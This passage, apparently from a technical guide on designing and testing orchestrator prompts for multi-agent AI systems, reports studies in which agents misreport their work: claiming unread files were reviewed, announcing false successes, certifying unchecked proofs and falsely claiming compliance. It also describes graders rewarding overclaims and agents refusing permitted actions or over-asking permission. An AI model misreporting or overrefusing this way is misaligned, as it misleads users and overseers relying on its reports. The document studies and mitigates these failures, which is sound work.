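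There is some reason to expect such a pattern. An agent that deliberately reads only a third of the files can report that it sampled them. With subagents, it may get through nearly all the files and miss a few by accident, and smaller gaps are easier to overlook. The averages imply that incomplete reviews missed about 23% of their files without subagents but only about 8% with them. The reviews that were still incomplete with subagents may also have been on harder tasks.

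Delegation could also have made reporting worse, since an orchestrator that sees only its subagents' reports may not know about a gap. The benchmark combines what all the agents read and scores only the final report, so it can't show whether a false claim began with the orchestrator or a subagent. The experiment also didn't test whether an orchestrator would disclose more gaps if it received a list of the files the agents had opened.

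The share of all runs avoids the selection problem because it includes every run in both conditions. But a user with a finished report needs to know how often a report that gives no warning of a gap comes from an incomplete review. Among such reports, which were either complete or misleading, the rate was 52% without subagents and 31% with them. Delegation made these reports more trustworthy, but nearly a third of those from runs with subagents were still wrong about, or didn't mention, files that no agent had touched.

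### Completion claims and misled judges

A transcript can show that an agent opened a file, but some claims depend on the state of another system. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have done something it hasn't, such as telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. On tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, agents from eight model families failed 1,730 times, and 36% of those failures were false successes. The share was nearly half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not be the only reason for the lower share.

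Advani also analyzed 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. The agent had recorded success in 76% of them. The sample excludes runs that stopped without recording success or failure, and the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

A developer might use another model to catch false successes. Advani tested how well five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell false successes from real ones. None had an AUROC above 0.65 with any prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A checklist of five completion criteria did not improve the best judge, Sonnet 4.5.

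When an agent had failed, the judges were more likely to believe it had finished if it claimed success than if it admitted failure. But removing the agent's closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so that message can't be the whole problem. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83 on new tasks, though it needed labeled examples and did much worse when moved between airline and retail tasks.

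Newer models may be better judges if they compare each claim with the records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on GPT-6 Astra that does this, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. On 419 reports from real coding sessions, it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same model scored about 80% when it had the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The 13-point difference suggests that a judge's instructions matter. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

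Even a careful judge needs accurate records. In an example from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and finished without checking the order's status. A judge with only the transcript would have seen the same forged message.

### Possible causes, and how far the results apply

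Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training might produce overclaiming. First, graders may read a convincing report without checking the work, and so reward a model more for claiming completion than for disclosing a gap. Second, training tasks may be easy enough that models do finish what they say they have finished. Training would then not distinguish a model that aims to complete the work from one that aims to report completion, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

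The benchmark does not test these hypotheses. OpenAI provides some support for the explanation based on graders, since it attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench, so the training did not solve the problem in this setting.

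Smyth and colleagues caution against applying their rates to all agent tasks. They used only five tasks, which they developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. Rates in ordinary use depend on what counts as a false report. Yang, He and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 sessions.

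### A report format with evidence

A developer can make gaps easier to notice by requiring a row for every item the user requested. For the twelve-file review, the system prompt could include this instruction:

> Begin your final report with a table with one row for each of the twelve files. Mark each file READ, PARTLY READ or NOT READ. Under "Evidence", cite the harness's log of opened lines and the result of any test. A reviewer's summary is not evidence that the reviewer read the file. Under "Not done", list the lines and checks that remain. If the log has no entry for a file, mark it NOT READ.

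Part of the resulting report might look like this:

| File | Status | Evidence | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | READ | Log: lines 1–220. A test login opened another customer's invoice. | Nothing |
| 9 | PARTLY READ | Log: lines 1–150 of 400. | Lines 151–400 |
| 11 | NOT READ | The repository returned "access denied". | Entire file |
| 12 | NOT READ | The reviewer reported no faults, but the log has no entry. | Entire file |

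The harness should write the log, because an agent could make the same false claim in a table as in a paragraph. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues for using records that the audited party does not write. The harness could also fill in the status column, leaving the orchestrator to explain the gaps.

The log can't show whether an agent understood what it read. On OverclaimBench, agents reported 83% of planted defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, it sometimes corrected the faulty step as it rewrote it, didn't notice the change, and then certified that it had checked every line. "READ" should therefore never be taken to mean "no faults".

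### Does a required format improve honesty?

Two experiments show that a required format can make reports more honest after a tool fails, but neither tested an orchestrator with subagents. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had already failed, such as a request to summarize a missing attachment. People scored 3,600 answers:

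| Instruction | False claims of success | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Use four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The four-field version also had different wording and rules, so the fields may not account for all of the improvement. Most tasks had only one step and all involved a failure, so the experiment couldn't show whether the format makes agents deny work they have completed.

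*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller change, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before answering, the model had to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Adding an instruction to verify the tool's output, without naming a failure status, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Models may be more likely to report a failure when the prompt gives them an explicit alternative to answering.

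The model was dishonest in 45% of cases when the tool reported success but blanked out the requested value, and in none when the tool returned an error. An orchestrator could face the same problem when a subagent returns a polished summary that omits a file. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) found that clearer wording in tool output greatly reduced overclaims about scope and completeness. A harness could therefore add a line such as "This reviewer opened 3 of 4 files" to each subagent's report.

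Agents can still get a required label wrong. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) had agents end each message to a customer with a tag for the stage of the task. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 chose the right tag 87% to 89% of the time after the work was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time partway through. The four-field format also had mixed results in *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), which used it with agents that had taken unauthorized actions. It did not significantly reduce false reports, and one model falsely claimed compliance more often.

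OverclaimBench asked every agent to describe its scope but did not compare report formats. Running its delegation tasks with and without the file table, and with and without the harness's log, would show whether the table helps an orchestrator disclose gaps and whether it still helps without the log.

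## How are orchestrator prompts tested and improved?

A developer can test an instruction by running the orchestrator with and without it and comparing what the agents do. The comparison can be misleading because an orchestrator with the same prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and because developers often change several things at once.

### Testing one instruction

The sample prompt for the twelve-file review contains the line "Open the cited line before you accept any fault." A developer could test it in six steps:

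1. Name the behavior. The orchestrator should look at the code before it accepts a reviewer's finding.
2. Define a measure that a program can take from the transcript, such as the share of accepted faults whose cited line the orchestrator opened first.
3. Change one instruction. Version A of the prompt omits the line, version B includes it, and the rest stays the same.
4. Hold the model and harness fixed, including the reasoning settings, tools, limits and subagents' prompts.
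5. Repeat the comparison on many sets of files.
6. Try the better version on reviews that played no part in writing or choosing it.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends, such as whether a flight reservation is in the database. The test of the cited-line rule needs both, because an orchestrator given version B might open every cited line and still accept the same false alarms. The instruction would then have changed the orchestrator's behavior without improving the review.

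Similar measures exist for the orchestrator's other decisions. Each needs to be paired with a second measure, because an orchestrator can usually improve the first by doing something unhelpful.

| Behavior | Measure | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Subtasks given to subagents ÷ all subtasks | Success, time and tokens |
| Brief completeness | Necessary items in the briefs ÷ all necessary items | Unnecessary items |
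| Surviving constraints | Constraints still binding in the last handoff ÷ constraints the user set | Permitted actions that agents refused |
| Checks performed | Accepted faults whose line the orchestrator opened first ÷ accepted faults | Repeated checks |
| Correct stopping | Runs that ended with the right one of the four outcomes ÷ all runs | Early and late stops, counted separately |
| Accurate reporting | Runs whose report has no false claim or hidden gap ÷ all runs | Share of incomplete runs that disclosed the gap |

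A program can count subagents and opened lines, but deciding whether a constraint is still binding may require a judge model. Judge models can score far too generously, as Harada and colleagues found when comparing them with programs.

The right number of subagents depends on the task, so no single delegation rate is ideal. Anthropic advises developers to test cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't. A test set containing only large reviews would favor a prompt that delegates everything, and the developer wouldn't discover the problem until users asked for small edits.

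The tasks can also be faulty. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each one, to prove that a solution exists and that the grader accepts it. If a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. Graders can penalize good work. Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

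### How many runs are enough?

Suppose version A produces a correct review 60% of the time, and the developer wants to detect an improvement to 70%. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance (called its power) of finding the improvement if it is real. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

**n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

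Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the bracket comes to about 1.886, and 1.886² ÷ 0.01 is about 356. The developer therefore needs 712 runs in total. Smaller improvements need many more:

| Success rate of version B (version A: 60%) | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1,471 |
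| 70% | 356 |
| 80% | 82 |
| 90% | 32 |

Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The table supports this only for improvements of roughly 30 percentage points, which a team refining a prompt that already works well will rarely see.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software bugs. The agent succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. But it solved 77 tasks all eight times and 28 never, so for 105 of the 150 tasks the seven extra runs only repeated the first result.

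A standard correction shows how much this matters. If a developer runs each task m times and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task, then:

**effective runs = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

Shen and colleagues' published counts imply a ρ of about 0.74, so the 1,200 runs estimate the agent's success rate about as precisely as 190 runs, each on a different task, would. A developer could detect the rise from 60% to 70% with 360 independent runs, but running 45 tasks eight times each would give only as much information as fewer than 60 independent runs.

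Testing both versions of a prompt on the same tasks helps because a task's difficulty then affects both sides of the comparison. If 14% of all tasks fail with version A but succeed with version B, and 4% do the reverse, the success rate would rise by 10 points. Running about 140 tasks once with each version would be enough to detect that difference.

 Both percentages here are shares of the whole task set, and a developer can only guess them before a small trial run.

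Repeated runs help measure reliability. An orchestrator that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). For products whose users expect the same behavior every time, Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that every run succeeds.

Comparing prompt versions on more measures also raises the chance of a false positive. If two versions are equally good and a developer compares them on all six behaviors in the earlier table at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one measure will show a difference, assuming the measures are independent. Developers can avoid this by choosing the main measure before the test.

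### What goes wrong in failed runs?

A developer also needs to know which behavior to work on. Several studies start from MAST, a classification of multi-agent failures introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). Cemri and colleagues studied seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' jobs, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

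Models have more trouble applying the list. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 label 851 MAST transcripts from ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic-One. Its macro-F1 score across the 14 kinds of failure was 0.372 out of 1. Some of the disagreement may come from the reference labels, since MAST used a judge model to annotate transcripts at scale.

One of these transcripts shows why the labels are hard to assign. The agents were building a file-transfer tool, and a reviewer asked them to support interrupted transfers. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. A judge that read only the last exchange would see tests and an approval, and could miss that the tests had nothing to do with the request.

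Liu and colleagues found that failures differed depending on how agents communicate. Verification problems were especially common in the centralized design, where one agent coordinates the others. However, all the centralized runs in this set came from Magentic-One, so another feature of that system could be the cause. The researchers report a similar pattern in 408 runs from a single codebase, but they had injected faults into most of those runs.

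An error that is common in failed runs didn't necessarily cause them to fail. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified errors in 3,211 failed debates between agents, then looked for the same errors in 500 successful ones. They found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
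|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were just as common in the successful debates as in the failed ones, but a developer who read only the failed debates might try to reduce these errors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so a rule against repeating steps might remove useful exploration.

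Pitre and colleagues also compared systems that differed in only one respect, using the same questions and correcting for the number of comparisons. Giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, and increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. The debates used open models, some small, and had no orchestrator dividing up a long task. Still, the results suggest checking whether agents have the evidence they need before rewriting their roles.

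Failure categories can also depend on how the judge assigns them. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) examined a classification of reasoning failures in which half the failures fit more than one category. The judge went through the categories in order and gave each failure one label. Swapping two steps in that order changed the most common category for 11 of 12 models. Giving the judge the same instructions as the human annotators raised its agreement with them from a kappa of 0.147 to 0.636. Before comparing two prompts by their failure categories, a developer should therefore have people label a sample, then revise the judge's instructions until its labels mostly agree with theirs.

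### Finding the step that caused a failure

If the twelve-file review misses a fault in file 9, the reviewer may have misread the code, or the orchestrator may have left something out of the brief. Each explanation calls for changes to a different prompt. Researchers call the task of finding the actual cause failure attribution. It is difficult partly because failed multi-agent runs often finish without any error message, as *MAESTRO* (2026) found.

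Early results were poor on the Who&When benchmark, which tests whether models can identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports best step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two sets of transcripts. Identifying the agent is easier. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent 59.8% of the time on one set, but the right step only 6.9% of the time. A developer who knows only that the orchestrator was at fault still doesn't know whether to change its planning, its brief or its checks.

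Part of the difficulty is that "the step that caused the failure" has several meanings. Many benchmarks use the first mistake an annotator sees. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The two steps can be far apart, because an agent can recover from a mistake.

Shen and colleagues replaced the annotator's judgment with an experiment. They restored the files to their exact state after a given step of a failed run, resumed the agent from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. Repeating this at different steps shows where the chance of success fell. For example, if the agent succeeds in 20 of 32 attempts from just before a step and 4 of 32 from just after it, that step reduced its chance of success from 63% to 13%.

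Four OpenAI models were then asked to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

The researchers calculated that abandoning each run at the measured drop and starting afresh would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge had marked brought no such gain. But the measurement took an average of 331 extra runs per failure, and the experiment used single coding agents, whose state is easier to rebuild than that of a team.

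A developer could use a much smaller version for an orchestrator. To investigate the missed fault in file 9, the developer could resume the review ten times from just before the orchestrator wrote the brief and ten times from just after. If the reviewers usually find the fault in the first set but not the second, the brief is the likely cause. Ten runs from each point would reveal only a large difference, but that may be enough to decide which prompt to edit.

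### How Anthropic changes its prompts

The Anthropic engineer who built the planner, generator and evaluator system later tried to make it cheaper, first by cutting most of the structure at once and adding some new ideas. According to Anthropic, the result didn't match the original's performance, and the engineer couldn't tell which of the removed parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time and reviewed the effect. Without the planner, for instance, the generator started building before it had a specification and produced an application with fewer features, so the engineer kept the planner.

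Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the engineer expected the stronger model to need less help. That makes it hard to tell whether a component had always been unnecessary or became unnecessary with the new model. Running the full system on Opus 4.6 as well would have distinguished these two possibilities.

Removing one part at a time can also hide a part's value when another part does the same job. For example, a prompt might tell the orchestrator to open every cited line and also to quote each faulty line in its report. Deleting either rule might change nothing, because the other still makes the orchestrator open the file. A developer who then deleted both as useless would lose the check. After a series of separate deletions, the developer should test the final prompt against the original.

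Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked how the team knows that a change to the system prompt is an improvement. Cat Wu of Anthropic answered, "We don't have complete confidence." The team first runs external and internal tests of whether Claude can fix bugs given a complete description of the task. It then runs behavioral tests built from user complaints in order of priority, such as the complaint that Claude finishes two of a task's five parts and asks whether to continue. A designated owner must approve every change to the system prompt.

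Tests built from complaints cover problems that users notice. Users often don't notice overclaims or missing constraints, so a developer is more likely to find these by reading a sample of transcripts.

The team also rereads its instructions to find cases where they would be wrong. One rule told Claude to verify every change to a user interface, which was usually sensible but wasteful when the user wanted one word replaced. The team rewrote the rule to explain why running the application helps with larger changes. Wu told Willison that even this version was probably flawed, because it doesn't define a large change.

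An incident in April 2026 shows how a harmful instruction can pass testing. To make Claude Code less wordy, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that included the words "keep text between tool calls to 25 words or less", as InfoQ (2026) reported. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline in quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests that removed parts of the prompt, and these showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

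A drop that small is hard to detect. If success fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the change would take about 2,900 independent runs per version, according to the sample-size formula. Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse, and the three changes affected different users at different times. Anthropic says the combination looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and that its tests didn't at first reproduce what users had reported. It also says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have missed the problem.

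### Searching for a better prompt automatically

A program can take over much of this cycle of testing and rewriting. For the twelve-file review, an automatic prompt search could work like this:

1. The program runs the current prompts on a set of practice reviews and scores the results.
2. A model reads the transcripts of the failures and proposes several new versions of one agent's prompt. It might, for example, add the user's exact request to the brief format.
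3. The program runs each version on the practice reviews and keeps the best one or a few.
4. It repeats the process, switching between the orchestrator's prompt and the reviewers' prompts, since a change to one can alter what the other needs.
5. When the budget runs out, the program tests the winning set of prompts on reviews it has not used.

The second step depends on the model attributing each failure to the right prompt. If it attributes a fault in the brief to the reviewer, the program will use its budget to rewrite the wrong prompt. The third step will reject most bad rewrites, but it can't produce the correct one.

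Some methods search over more than prompt wording. Liu and colleagues mention AFlow, which searches over workflows, and MaAS, which searches over system designs. Such a search might find a better system, but a developer couldn't credit the improvement to any one instruction.

*Agents that Matter* found that automatic rewriting doesn't always improve success. It can also be expensive. Testing 20 versions of a prompt on 100 tasks takes 2,000 runs, or about $2,000 at a dollar a run, and Arya and Jain's command-line tasks cost close to that much per run. Automatic rewriting makes most sense for a prompt that will run many thousands of times.

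A search can also select a prompt that scored well by chance. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 60% and each is tested on a separate set of 100 tasks, their scores will typically vary by about 5 percentage points either way, and the best will score about 69% on average. This would look like a nine-point gain, but all of it would be due to chance. Testing every version on the same tasks reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

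The fifth step exposes the error, because a lucky prompt should fall back to about 60% on new tasks. This check works only once, because if the developer revises the prompt after a disappointing result and tests it on the same reserved tasks, those tasks have become part of the search.

### Training the orchestrator instead

A developer who can change the model's weights can also train the orchestrator to delegate well while keeping the system prompt the same. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program gives each run a reward, and training makes the choices in high-reward runs more likely.

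The reward then serves as a delegation rule. Suppose a correct review earns 1 point and each subagent subtracts 0.02. A correct review with three subagents earns 0.94, while one with 50 earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer from an orchestrator working alone. This discourages the overuse of subagents that Anthropic saw in its early research system. But if three subagents raise the chance of a correct review from 60% to 65%, they add 0.05 to the expected reward and subtract 0.06. The model would learn to work alone and give up the extra accuracy. A developer has to decide how much an additional correct review is worth, as Arya and Jain had to choose a value for δ.

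Luo and colleagues' work on checking suggests that training can teach a skill that a sentence in a prompt can't. In *AgenTracer*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to locate failures beat much larger commercial models by up to 18% on Who&When. But a prompt is easier to correct, because a developer can read it and delete a bad rule the same day, while removing a bad behavior from the weights may take more training.

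Training can also fit the test more closely than a prompt search can. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, demonstrated this with models trained to find errors in agents' transcripts. They used *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. In one of its agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error. Choosing the last step that contained reasoning, whatever its content, therefore gave the right answer 99.7% of the time.

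Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on these transcripts scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, leaving the error itself unchanged, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9. The test tasks were separate from the training tasks, but both contained the same accidental clue.

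New tasks from the same source may be too similar to the practice tasks to reveal overfitting. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to label failures, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.490 to 0.226 when they tested it on a framework missing from its training data. The tasks reserved for testing an orchestrator should include some from a different codebase or group of users, with subagents that fail in ways the practice tasks didn't include.

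## Does a prompt written for one model work on another?

A system prompt usually still works after a developer switches to a new model. Anthropic, for example, says Claude Opus 5 performs well with prompts written for Opus 4.8. But a prompt contains corrections for the older model's weaknesses, and the new model may have different weaknesses.

Advice on delegation varies widely between models. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommended telling that model explicitly when parallel subagents would help. Opus 5 delegates more readily, so Anthropic suggests limiting its delegation. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may delegate less than a developer wants, and suggests telling it to delegate whenever parallel work could save time or improve quality. A developer who copied that instruction into a prompt for Opus 5 would probably get too many subagents on small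 tasks.

### Why prompts age

An instruction that corrects one model's behavior can make the next model overdo it. Developers wrote lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because older models underused their tools. Anthropic says Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts and may overuse a tool described this way, so it recommends a plain "Use this tool when...". Similarly, verification instructions written for older models lead Opus 5 to repeat checks it already makes on its own.

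Instructions to be brief can also become outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than earlier models, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to revisit instructions like "be concise". An orchestrator with that instruction still in its prompt might leave constraints out of its briefs.

An instruction written for a new model can also harm an older one. The 25-word limit that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026 was meant for Opus 4.7, but it also made Opus 4.6 worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company now tests every prompt change on each model and restricts model-specific instructions to the model they target.

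As developers add instructions to a prompt, some begin to conflict. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined a 1,490-line version of Claude Code's prompt from February 2026. One section told the model to "ALWAYS use" its to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code changes said never to use it. Mason found four direct contradictions like this and 13 cases of overlapping rules. For instance, the rule to read a file before editing it appeared in three places with slightly different wording. Mason labeled the problems by hand and estimates that simple software could have detected 20 of the 21 found, but didn't measure how often they caused mistakes.

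Anthropic later found conflicting instructions in records of its own employees' sessions. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, skill files and user's message contained different instructions. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder first. Better instruction following doesn't necessarily solve this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* says that GPT-5 follows instructions much better than earlier models but can struggle when the instructions are vague or conflicting.

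### Anthropic's shorter prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Cat Wu told Willison that Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model, and that older models keep the full version.

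Some of the removed text had a replacement:

| Subject | Earlier approach | Newer approach |
|---|---|---|
| Code comments | Write none by default, and never more than one short line | Match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code |
| Changes to a user interface | Always verify them | Run the application after larger changes, because testing the server alone doesn't reveal what users experience |
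| Tools | Give examples, and repeat instructions in the system prompt and tool description | Describe each tool once, and give it clearly named options |
| Code review and verification | Put the full procedures in the system prompt | Put them in skill files that the model opens when needed |

Anthropic had banned most code comments because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The ban gave the wrong result when a user wanted detailed documentation or when complicated code needed a long explanation. Newer models can judge what a particular file needs, using the surrounding code as evidence.

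An orchestrator can't infer its authority in the same way, because the code under review doesn't show whether the user has allowed edits. "Do not edit any file" should therefore remain an absolute rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions and recommends decision rules for matters of judgment, such as when to search again.

Anthropic's advice on examples is less consistent. Its July article says examples of tool use restrict what newer models try, but its general prompting guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. Both could be right, since an example of a finished report fixes a layout that should stay the same, while an example of a search may discourage the model from searching in other ways.

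Relying on a model's judgment can also fail when its instructions are out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), a project's instruction file conflicted with its existing code. Claude Code followed the code in 7.5% of choices and Codex in 0.8%. Adding one sentence raised these figures to 94.4% and 88.3%. Without that sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the old instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and 17 of those 20 then failed the project's original tests. Even a short prompt may need to state which source takes priority.

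### OpenAI's changing advice

OpenAI's guidance became shorter over several model generations, though not steadily. The *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warned that the model could end long tasks early and recommended a block of text telling it to persist. Another block required a plan with two to five milestones, exactly one in progress at a time, and a status update at least every eight or so tool calls.

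The same guide demonstrated how to repair a contradictory prompt. An event-planning agent had instructions both to avoid clarifying questions and to ask one to three when key details were missing. In testing, it sometimes refused to propose a plan without asking more questions. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 the prompt and examples of failures, had it identify the responsible lines, and then asked for small edits in a separate call.

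For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended starting over with the smallest prompt that preserved the product's requirements. It said older prompts often prescribed too many steps because earlier models needed more help. But it still told developers of coding agents to be explicit about delegation.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal coding runs, shorter prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10–15%, cut token use by 41–66% and lowered cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and doesn't say which deletions helped. It recommends stating each rule once and removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, repeating the same tests after each removal. It also warns that repeating "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe, expected actions.

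The GPT-6.2 guide then returned to long passages. Much like those in the GPT-5.1 guide, they tell the model to finish every part of the request, make reasonable assumptions and check the result before stopping. Old weaknesses can return in new models, so deleted instructions are worth keeping on file.

### Is a shorter prompt better?

A prompt's length by itself seems to matter less than its contents. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on tasks that required several rounds of tool use:

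| System prompt | Average input tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, written out twice | 452 | 23.6 |
| Default with two added instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| Default with all the added instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

Doubling the length made almost no difference, while two relevant instructions raised the score by 13 points. Each score comes from one run, and scores can vary by up to 3 points, so the last two prompts may be equally good. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) also compared a 38-word description with a 664-word one containing the same facts, and the longer one did not hurt performance, even for small models.

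Newer models still benefit from rules that tell them something new. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied rules that developers had added to real skill files, such as an instruction to read a particular index file. They gave models requests that needed the rule, with either the old or the new version of the file. The added rules raised compliance on all 21 models, by an average of 41 percentage points for the 16 open ones. Newer generations gained about as much as older ones. Most of the improvement came from rules that named a command or path missing from the old file.

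This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because deleting general advice about comments differs from deleting the location of a project's index. Wang and colleagues also found a risk in moving rules to files that load on demand. When four agents had to decide whether to open the skill file, they kept only 51% of the improvement on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all of it, while the three open models kept about 38%. A verification rule moved out of the system prompt may therefore have no effect if the model doesn't open the file.

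Neither vendor's evaluation measures delegation or constraint handling separately. An orchestrator could pass a coding test even if it started unnecessary subagents, and possibly even if it edited a forbidden file. A finding of "no measurable loss" also depends on how sensitive the tests are, and Anthropic's internal tests at first did not detect the harm from the 25-word limit.

An independent experiment found that longer delegation instructions helped models in the GPT-5.6 family, for which OpenAI recommends shorter prompts. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* compared a short and a detailed prompt on 200 tasks that required teams to recreate a program without seeing its code. The short prompt explained the delegation tools and told the lead agent to assign tasks that didn't conflict. The detailed one described planning, implementation and verification, and told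 the lead to collect every worker's report.

With the short prompt, leads that could keep working while their workers ran scored about six points lower than leads that had to wait. In the runs the researchers inspected, the leads that didn't have to wait often acted on partial results or finished before their workers did. The detailed prompt closed the gap, but teams made about three times as many tool calls with it. The instruction to collect every report might have closed the gap by itself, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

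### Testing a prompt on a new model

Prompts tuned to one model don't transfer predictably. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts optimized for one model on other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt that most improved its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of seven other models worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed system prompts lowered accuracy on a language-reasoning test by an average of 1.4%.

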